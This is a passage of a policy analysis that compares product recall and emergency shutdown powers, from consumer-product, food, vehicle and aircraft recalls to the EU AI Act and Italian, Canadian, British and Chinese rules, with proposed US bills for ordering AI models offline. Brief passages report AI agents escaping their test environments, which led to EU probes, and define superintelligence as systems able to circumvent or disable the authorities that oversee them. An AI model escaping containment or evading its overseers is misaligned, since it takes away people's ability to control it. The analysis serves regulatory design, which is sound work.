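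The CPSC therefore negotiates almost all recalls. The company proposes a correction plan, and if it can start the recall within 20 working days, CPSC staff usually don't make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. That gives the company a reason to come forward, because such a finding could help customers who sue it.

Once the CPSC has announced a recall, nobody may sell the product, not even a shop that has never dealt with the manufacturer. A similar rule for AI models would cover the independent hosting companies that the FRONTIER Act does not, but the government would have to publish every order, including provisional ones.

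Companies must also report a possible hazard "immediately", which the CPSC interprets as within 24 hours of having enough information. A "knowing and willful" failure to report or to obey a recall order is punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence also covers directors, officers and agents who authorise, order or carry out the violation.

Until 2008, prosecutors also had to show that the CPSC had already notified the company of its violation. Congress removed that condition, so a company can now be guilty of a crime for failing to report a product hazard even if no official has acted. The prison terms in both AI bills are narrower, because they apply only when someone defies an existing order.

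### The Gree dehumidifier case

Gree Electric Appliances of Zhuhai, in China, made dehumidifiers that could overheat and catch fire. Gree USA sold them in the United States. Charley Loh, the chief executive of Gree USA, and Simon Chu, its chief administrative officer, were both part-owners.

By September 2012, the two executives had received several reports that the dehumidifiers were dangerous and knew they had to tell the CPSC immediately, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. They did not tell the agency for at least six months and kept selling the machines. In the first four months of 2013, they sold 285,596 defective dehumidifiers to American retailers, according to government figures in Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). Recall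 notices eventually linked Gree dehumidifiers to more than 450 fires.

In March 2019, a federal grand jury charged Loh and Chu with conspiracy, knowing and wilful failure to report, and wire fraud (*Indictment*, 2019). Prosecutors alleged that the men kept quiet to avoid paying for a recall. On 16 November 2023, after a six-day trial, a jury convicted both men of conspiracy and failure to report but acquitted them of wire fraud, according to Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025).

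Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for each man, and the defence asked for probation. On 16 June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Loh to 40 months and Chu to 38, each followed by three years of supervised release. She fined Loh $12,000 and Chu $5,000. Chu's lawyer had argued that Chu played only a minor part, but Fischer disagreed because Chu owned a third of the company, knew about the problem and gained from the delay.

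Both men appealed their convictions and sentences, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). The judgment in *USA vs. Charley Loh* (2025) ordered Loh to report to prison by 15 September 2025.

Under 18 U.S.C. 371, it is a crime for two or more people to agree to obstruct a federal agency by deceit. If two executives agreed to tell the Commerce Department that a model was off while they kept it running, prosecutors could charge them with conspiracy under this existing law, even if the emergency order turned out to be invalid.

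The sentences depended heavily on the size of the loss. Because the conspiracy was a fraud on the CPSC, Fischer used the federal sentencing guideline for fraud, which recommends longer sentences when victims lose more. Prosecutors put the loss at more than $306 million, the total retail price of the units sold after the company should have reported. Fischer instead used a range of $9.5 million to $25 million, taken from the company's settlement.

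That method would work badly for a prohibited AI model, since customers who paid for access and got it may have lost nothing. The judge would have to measure the danger in some other way. Unless the model had caused harm, the sentence would probably be well below the ten-year maximum in the AI bills.

Gree USA pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine. Its Chinese parent and a Hong Kong affiliate avoided conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while a company meets conditions. The companies' criminal settlement totaled $91 million, on top of a $15.45 million civil penalty in 2016.

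Loh's lawyer complained that the Chinese executives who had pressed his client to delay the recall went unpunished. According to Courthouse News, a prosecutor replied that charging people who live in China was practically impossible. If a Chinese AI developer violated a US order, any prosecution would probably fall on its American partners for the same reason.

The case may deter other executives, but the sentences came almost 13 years after the first warnings, far too late to get a dangerous product out of people's homes.

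### How rare these prosecutions are

The Gree case was the first prosecution of executives for failing to report under the consumer-safety law. *First-Ever Indictment for Failure to Report* (Gentine, 2019) notes that the CPSC had previously pursued criminal cases over other violations. Morrison Foerster (2025) counted only two criminal resolutions with companies in the history of the law: Gree's in 2021 and one with Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey appliance seller, in August 2025.

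Royal Sovereign sold more than 33,000 portable air conditioners that the government linked to over 40 fires and a death. In 2010 the company told the CPSC that it knew of two fires and had stopped selling the affected units. But it allegedly knew of at least 16 fires and was still distributing the units, according to Peters & Peters' *ESG Enforcement Tracker*. A developer that falsely reported that it had switched off a model would be doing much the same thing.

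Royal Sovereign pleaded guilty to failing to report defective air conditioners and agreed to a civil penalty of $16.025 million. In April 2026 a judge added a criminal fine of $8 million and $395,786 in restitution (Justice Department, *New Jersey Company Sentenced for Failing to Report Dangerously Defective Air Conditioners*). The company has since closed, so the government may struggle to collect.

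### Food, medical devices and the Park doctrine

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act on dangerous food much faster than the CPSC can on a dehumidifier. A 2011 law lets it act when food is contaminated or has an undeclared allergen and there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The FDA must first give the company a chance to stop distribution and recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately. The FDA must then offer a hearing within two days, after which it can order a recall.

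The FDA first used this power to order a recall in April 2018, when Triangle Pharmanaturals refused to recall salmonella-contaminated products containing kratom, a plant that some people take for pain. The FDA has a similar power over medical devices, with a hearing within ten days, but it can't order recalls of most medicines.

The FRONTIER Act gives the government more time than these deadlines do. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could still wait another 30 days for a decision. AI evidence may be harder to assess than a salmonella test, but the FDA's example suggests that Congress could at least require a short first hearing within days.

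Refusing to obey an FDA recall order for food or devices is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove a guilty state of mind. The maximum rises to three years for a repeat offence or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead.

The same misdemeanour covers executives who fail to prevent violations, under a rule called the Park doctrine. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, warned the company, and found rodents again on a later visit. Park said he had left the problem to capable subordinates. A jury convicted him anyway, and the judge fined him $250.

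In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. The government had to prove that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

Most penalties under the responsible corporate officer doctrine have been light, but they can include jail. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives after a large salmonella outbreak, even though they had not known their company's eggs were contaminated.

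President Trump's 2025 executive order on regulatory crimes makes such cases less likely. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects fewer misdemeanour plea agreements, because the FDA must now consider whether someone knew their conduct was unlawful before referring them for prosecution. The order doesn't affect the felony charge for intentional deception.

Prosecutors couldn't use the Park doctrine under either AI bill, because both require a guilty state of mind. If everybody at a developer forgot about an automated rollout, a Park-style misdemeanour could apply to the executive who had the authority to stop it. This would give executives a strong reason to check that staff had followed an order, but it would also threaten people with prison for honest mistakes. A civil fine could deal with those mistakes more fairly, and if Congress wanted personal liability without knowledge, fining one named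 executive would be enough.

### Cars that the manufacturer can fix remotely

A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify owners and fix the cars free of charge. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation and a public meeting. Dealers may not deliver a new car covered by a recall until they have fixed it, but no general federal rule stops them from selling unrepaired used ones.

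Defying a vehicle recall order is not a crime in itself, though civil penalties for a related series of violations can exceed $100 million. Misleading NHTSA about a defect that caused death or serious injury is punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors can also use general laws against fraud and false records.

In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out the dragging. In November 2024, the company admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors.

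Recalls by software update most closely resemble changing a hosted AI model. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the new warnings and controls over the internet, so most owners didn't have to visit a garage. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, and the cars stayed on the road throughout.

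In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update worked, after crashes involving cars that had received it. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix, and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

A government that orders a developer to install a new safeguard faces the same problem. The developer can easily show that every request now passes through a new classifier, but that doesn't show that the classifier stops dangerous requests. The government would need to test the updated model, and the order should forbid the developer from letting customers switch off the safeguard.

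### The order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people. A Lion Air crash the previous October had killed 189. China had grounded the aircraft on 11 March and European regulators on 12 March, but the FAA waited until wreckage evidence and satellite data suggested similarities between the two flights.

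The order barred US airlines from flying the 737-8 and 737-9, the two versions then in service, and barred anyone else from flying them in US territory. It took effect immediately, without a hearing. Aircraft already in the air could finish their journeys, and the FAA could allow flights without passengers for storage, testing or repair.

A model order could include similar exceptions for hospitals and repair work.

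The FAA addressed its order to the operators, so Boeing could keep building the aircraft, which it did until January 2020. An AI order addressed to everyone who operates a named model would likewise apply to independent cloud companies.

An airline that defied the grounding would have faced civil fines, with each flight counting as a separate violation, and could have lost its operating certificate. Aviation law has no specific prison term for flying a grounded airliner. There is little need for one, because a 737 is hard to hide and passengers would have refused to board.

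The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020 but required new flight-control software, wiring changes, and other work on each aircraft before it could carry passengers again. Pilots also needed new training.

The grounding lasted 616 days. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, keeping a model offline for that long would take a provisional order, a final order and at least six renewals, each with a new finding. The renewals would protect a developer from an order left in place only because officials failed to act, but they would also create at least six deadlines that the Secretary could miss while engineers were still working on a repair.

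Nobody went to prison over the 737 MAX. Prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading it about the flight-control system before the crashes. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request. A jury acquitted the only person charged, former Boeing pilot Mark Forkner, in March 2022.

### The ban on the Samsung Galaxy Note 7

Samsung released the Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016, and some of the batteries soon caught fire. The company and the CPSC announced a US recall on 15 September. Samsung supplied replacements with batteries from another manufacturer, but some of those caught fire too. On 13 October, the CPSC extended the recall to all 1.9 million phones sold in the United States.

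The next day the Department of Transportation banned the phones from aircraft, effective noon Eastern time on 15 October. Nobody could carry one on their person, in hand luggage or in checked baggage on a flight to, from or within the United States, or send one as air cargo. The maximum civil penalty was $179,933 per violation per day.

A wilful or reckless violation could also be punished by up to five years in prison, or ten if the phone injured or killed someone. Recklessness is easier to prove than the wilfulness the FRONTIER Act requires. For example, a person who suspected their phone was a Note 7 and deliberately ignored the risk could be guilty.

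The department was using an emergency power over hazardous materials, which it can exercise without notice or a hearing. The law defines an "imminent hazard" as one that is substantially likely to cause serious harm before a formal proceeding to reduce the risk could finish.

That definition would add the time limit missing from the FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent." If the ordinary procedure would take 40 days, the Secretary would have to show that serious harm was likely within those 40 days.

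Samsung also used software to make people give up their phones. In December 2016 it announced an update that would stop US phones from charging. By January 2017, owners had returned about 96% of the roughly three million phones sold worldwide. On 10 January the Transportation Department stopped requiring airlines to announce the ban before boarding, although the ban remained in force.

### How many recalled products come back

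The Note 7 recall was unusually successful. At a 2017 workshop, CPSC staff reported that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled consumer products overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. The overall rate was higher because companies can recover unsold stock from warehouses and shops. The 6% figure probably understates the effect of recalls, since many people throw a cheap product away without telling anyone.

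Recalled cars are repaired more often because manufacturers can find the owners through registration records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that owners had got about 65% of recalled cars repaired. NHTSA has put the average at about 75%.

A model that runs only on the developer's servers is like unsold stock in one warehouse, while copies at cloud companies are like stock in shops. A manufacturer can usually recover stock from shops because it knows where the goods are.

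Recalling copies of a model from customers' own computers is more like recalling cars. The developer knows who the customers are, but each customer has to delete its own copy. If 1,000 companies had copies and complied at the same rate as car owners, between 250 and 350 would still have the model.

Published model weights are like household goods that have already been sold, but they are much harder to recall. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 6% deleted it, 9,400 copies would remain. Even at the Note 7's 96% return rate, 400 would remain. Anyone who kept a copy could make thousands more.

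The percentage of people who comply also doesn't show who kept the product. Most people who ignore a dehumidifier recall are busy or unaware of it, and each machine returned removes one fire risk. But the criminals the government was worried about may be among those who ignore an order against a dangerous model, so deletion by 96% of users could reduce the danger by much less than 96%.

### What would work for AI models

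A ban on further sales is probably the most useful recall rule to borrow. Public notice makes it easy for honest resellers to comply and hard for others to claim ignorance. The CPSC's civil penalties cover sellers who should have known about a recall. That standard seems fair for a cloud company with a legal department, but it would be harsh as a basis for a prison sentence.

Personal liability could also work. The Gree jury convicted two executives under a "knowing and willful" standard, so the FRONTIER Act's wilfulness requirement would not necessarily prevent convictions. But a prosecution that slow could not replace an injunction while a model is still running.

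The FRONTIER Act already provides for correction plans, but it could add a reporting rule like the one for vehicle recalls, which requires carmakers to report regularly on how many recalled cars they have fixed. An order could require a developer to report each week which services, partners and customers had stopped using the model or installed the repair. Those reports would give investigators specific statements to check.

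It is harder to prove that an AI model is dangerous than to prove that a consumer product is. Investigators could take apart a Gree dehumidifier and examine its compressor and plastics, but a model's dangerous ability may appear only with an unusual prompt. Many products also have agreed safety tests. Of the two main AI bills, only the U.S. Senate bill would have guaranteed such a test for frontier models.

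The table compares these powers with the June 2026 export order and the two main AI bills. The prison terms are maximums for defying an order and don't include penalties for separate crimes such as fraud.

| Power | Who orders, and how quickly | What must stop or change | Maximum prison term | State of mind for the crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product recall | CPSC; years if the company contests it | Sales stop; the company repairs, replaces or refunds | 5 years | Knowing and wilful |
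| Food recall | FDA; distribution can stop at once, with a hearing within two days | Distribution stops; the company recalls the food | 1 year; 3 for a repeat offence or intent to deceive | None for the basic offence |
| Vehicle recall | NHTSA; after an investigation and public meeting | The company notifies owners and fixes the cars | None | Not applicable |
| 737 MAX grounding | FAA; immediately | Airlines stop flying the aircraft | None specific to grounding | Not applicable |
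| Galaxy Note 7 flight ban | Transportation Department; the next day | Passengers and shippers keep the phone off aircraft | 5 years; 10 if the phone injures or kills someone | Wilful or reckless |
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department; the same day | The company needs a licence to give foreigners access | 20 years | Wilful |
| 2024 Senate bill | Under Secretary of Commerce; after a review of up to 90 days | The developer may not deploy the model | 10 years | Knowing |
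| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce; immediately if the risk is too imminent for notice | Development, deployment or internal use stops or changes | 10 years | Wilful |

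## Powers outside the United States

Since August 2026, the European Union has had the legal power to take a frontier AI model off the market, but the only penalty it can impose on a company that refuses is a fine. Italy and Britain can imprison people for ignoring certain privacy or safety orders, though neither country wrote the relevant laws with AI models in mind.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

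Article 93 of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". Despite the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The Commission's AI Office would normally take other steps before making such a request. It can first demand documents. If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of serious harm across the EU from a very capable model), it can test the model itself or appoint experts to test it, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any safety commitments the provider offers there legally binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares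 this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

But the text doesn't require any of these steps before a withdrawal. The Commission needs an evaluation first only if it wants the provider to add safeguards, and that evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The withdrawal clause has no such condition, so the most drastic measure has the loosest conditions. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the clause doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or an imminent danger. But EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so a judge would probably ask why a safeguard wouldn't have been enough.

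The European Commission added a faster power in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the AI Act. The regulation sets no time limit on these measures, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts at most 45 days.

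This interim power looks open to legal challenge. The AI Act lets the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but it doesn't mention interim orders against models. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission has used procedural rules to give itself a new power. The power is also worded to apply "before opening proceedings". Read literally, this means the Commission would lose it once it opened a formal case, when it would have the most evidence.

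A provider could at least raise these arguments quickly. The EU's Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, and a provider can ask the EU courts to suspend a decision during the review. A developer under a provisional order in the United States would mostly have to wait for a final order before raising such arguments in court.

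American drafters could usefully copy the rules on access. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand its weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging, so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains nothing comparable.

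### What a provider would pay for refusing

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Negligence is a much lower standard than "knowingly" or "wilfully", so a company that forgot to withdraw a model from one cloud service could be fined. Nobody can be imprisoned under Article 101, and the fines apply to providers, not their executives.

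Because the maximum fine is based on the preceding year's turnover, it is small relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue. If Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $5.6 billion, four times its revenue for the third quarter of that year, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million. The company took in more than that in an average day in the third quarter of 2026. A full year at that pace would bring in $68 billion and raise the maximum to about $2 billion.

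The Commission also can't collect a fine quickly. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A daily penalty would put more pressure on a company that kept a model online than a single fine would. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount, but it expressly allows the Commission only to impose fines. This may be a drafting mistake, and it matters most when a provider ignores an order to withdraw a model.

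A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act partly fills the gap. The text on EUR-Lex gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office can have such a system prohibited, withdrawn or recalled. It can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For Anthropic, that would be less than $1 million a day, based on the same estimate of its 2025 revenue.

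These powers cover the finished product, not the model behind it. The AI Office could take a company's chatbot offline, but it would need Article 93 or an interim order to stop the company from selling access to the same model through its API. A US bill could apply the same inspections and daily penalties to both products and models.

### Whether the EU has used these powers

The Commission has not publicly ordered any provider to withdraw a model. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data.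 Other companies received questions about security, outside testing and monitoring.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, acknowledged that the companies had reported incidents but said the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A regulator that relies on companies' reports may learn of an incident too late to order a withdrawal.

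In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The AI Act largely exempts research, which could protect a developer whose model escaped from an internal test. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during that research.

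The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other campaigners urged EU leaders to use every available measure, up to removing models from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

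The best evidence that such a power could work comes from another EU law, the Digital Services Act. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later, and that August the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw them binding. But a frontier developer asked to withdraw its best model would have much more reason to fight than TikTok, which gave up one feature in two countries.

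### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has used privacy law to restrict several chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT had no age checks and the company had shown no legal basis for using personal data in training. ChatGPT can't operate without processing what its users type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy, which ComplexDiscovery describes as a temporary withdrawal of the service.

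The Garante then published a list of what OpenAI had to change. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The episode took four weeks. A drafter could copy the practice of publishing such a list, which let OpenAI know early on what would end the ban.

OpenAI complied with the order, but determined users in Italy could easily evade the ban on ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose at the same time.

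DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. The Garante sent it questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it hadn't entered the Italian market, that EU privacy law didn't apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the website still worked and that existing users could log in. The authority therefore ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

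Before the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued its order, DeepSeek had already made its service harder to find by removing the app. The order applied to two DeepSeek companies in China. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so an Italian business could still run its own copy.

The Garante warned DeepSeek that ignoring the order could be a crime under Article 170 of Italy's privacy code, punishable by three months to two years in prison. The offence is hard to use because the breach must cause "concrete harm" to someone whose data the company processes, and that person must file a complaint before prosecutors can act. Until Italy added these conditions in 2021, ignoring an order was enough to commit the offence.

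These limits may be reasonable for a privacy breach, but they would make a law on catastrophic risk ineffective. A developer who defied an order and kept a dangerous model running would commit no crime if nobody had yet been harmed, even though the order was meant to prevent that harm. No prosecution over the DeepSeek order appears to have followed. Even without these limits, Italy would have struggled to bring executives from China to trial.

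### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The act would have let a minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to stop using it or offering it, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe its use posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Harm to one person would have been enough, and the harm could have been psychological or economic.

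The bill did not make it a crime to ignore the minister's order. Instead, the minister could have filed a copy of the order in the Federal Court, which would have made it enforceable as the court's own order. A company that ignored it could then have been punished for contempt. An injunction under the FRONTIER Act would have a similar effect, but the Attorney General would have to sue first.

Canada has used contempt of court to enforce orders made under its human rights law. A tribunal ordered John Ross Taylor to stop running a telephone line with recorded messages attacking Jewish people, and the order was filed with the Federal Court, which gave it the force of a court order. Taylor kept the line running and went to prison for contempt in the early 1980s. The case shows that breaching a filed order can lead to prison, though Taylor was running a phone line and had fewer legal resources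 than a frontier developer would.

The Canadian bill also contained a crime that didn't depend on any order. A person would have been guilty if they made an AI system available knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or being reckless about that risk, and the system then caused such harm or damage. The maximum sentence for an individual would have been five years less a day, probably because Canada's constitution guarantees a jury trial for offences that carry five years or more. A company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

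This crime would cover a gap in the US bills, which allow prison sentences only after an official has prohibited a model. In Canada, an executive who read an alarming test report and released the model anyway could have been guilty without hearing from the government. But prosecutors would have had to prove what the model was likely to do and that it caused the harm, which they can mostly avoid when there is a prohibition order. A US law could include both offences and apply the Canadian one to releases that cause a disaster before the government acts.

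### Britain's workplace notices

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets safety inspectors serve a prohibition notice to stop an activity that they believe involves a risk of serious personal injury. The notice can take effect immediately, without a hearing or a judge. Ignoring it is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, and the Act doesn't specify a state of mind for the offence. A director can also be guilty if the company committed the offence through the director's neglect.

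The employer can appeal to an employment tribunal within 21 days, but the notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. The tribunal decides for itself whether the risk was serious enough to justify the notice. In a 2018 case about corroded stairs on a Chevron oil platform, the UK Supreme Court held that tribunals could consider test results that arrived after the inspector's decision.

Letting a tribunal consider new evidence is probably the best part to copy. Evidence about AI improves quickly, and a developer should be able to show that later tests found the model safe. A US judge reviewing a FRONTIER Act order would instead look mostly at the evidence the Secretary had at the time.

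Inspectors use these notices regularly, and courts sometimes imprison people who defy them. In 2015 a judge sentenced Eze Kinsley, a property developer in Essex, to 30 months for offences that included ignoring prohibition notices on a building site and attacking an inspector. But while an inspector can see that a roof is unsafe, they would need specialist help to judge an AI model, and they couldn't tell by sight that a data centre was running a copy.

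### The British "kill switch" and the superintelligence bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to give a minister an emergency power to shut down an AI system or data centre that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data-centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. The government would give them as much notice as possible, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court.

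The drills are worth copying because regular practice could expose the kind of confusion that delayed OpenAI's staff when they had to stop a research model in September 2026. Computer Weekly's account doesn't mention a criminal penalty for defying the minister.

Members of the House of Lords later proposed similar amendments, but the government rejected the idea. Mondaq (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as telling BBC News that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off", because blocking access wouldn't stop others from developing or misusing it elsewhere. This is a fair point about models that run abroad, but a poor reason to reject a power over data centres in Britain, because shutting them down could stop an attack that was running on them.

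In September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, and let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build it. Mondaq's summary describes no offences or prison terms.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can circumvent or disable the human authorities responsible for dealing with it. Officials would have to predict what a system could do against a government trying to stop it. This test could work for an order, but a jury would struggle to decide beyond reasonable doubt whether a system met it. The bill's focus on precursors is more practical, because officials can count chips and inspect data centres before anyone has built the system.

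The bill has little chance of becoming law. Mondaq notes that bills from individual MPs rarely pass and that this one had no government support. Its next debate was scheduled for 13 November. The government has no AI bill of its own, and its next full legislative programme is due in late 2027 at the earliest. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office. *Business Quarter* reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British law.

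### China's power to suspend AI services

China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, let regulators order a provider to correct a violation. If the provider refuses, or if the violation is serious, they can suspend the service. The rules cover services for the public in China and exclude purely internal use. They also cover political content, so regulators can use the power that could stop a dangerous model to suspend a service for output that criticises the government.

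China's rules refer serious cases to the criminal law. Under Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law, an internet company that ignores an order to meet its security duties can be guilty of a crime, but as in Italy, defiance alone isn't enough. Certain serious consequences must also follow. The people responsible face up to three years in prison.

Chinese regulators have used the power on a small scale. In 2024, officials in Chongqing made an AI writing website suspend its text generator for 15 days because of its content. The case shows that the power works against a small domestic company, but is weak evidence that it would work against a frontier developer.

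China's internet regulator can have other organisations block access to foreign services that break the rules. Blocking is more effective than serving an order on a company with no local staff, but it depends on China's national system of internet filtering. The United States has no such system, but an American law could require US cloud companies and app stores to stop offering a foreign model once the government had published an order against it.
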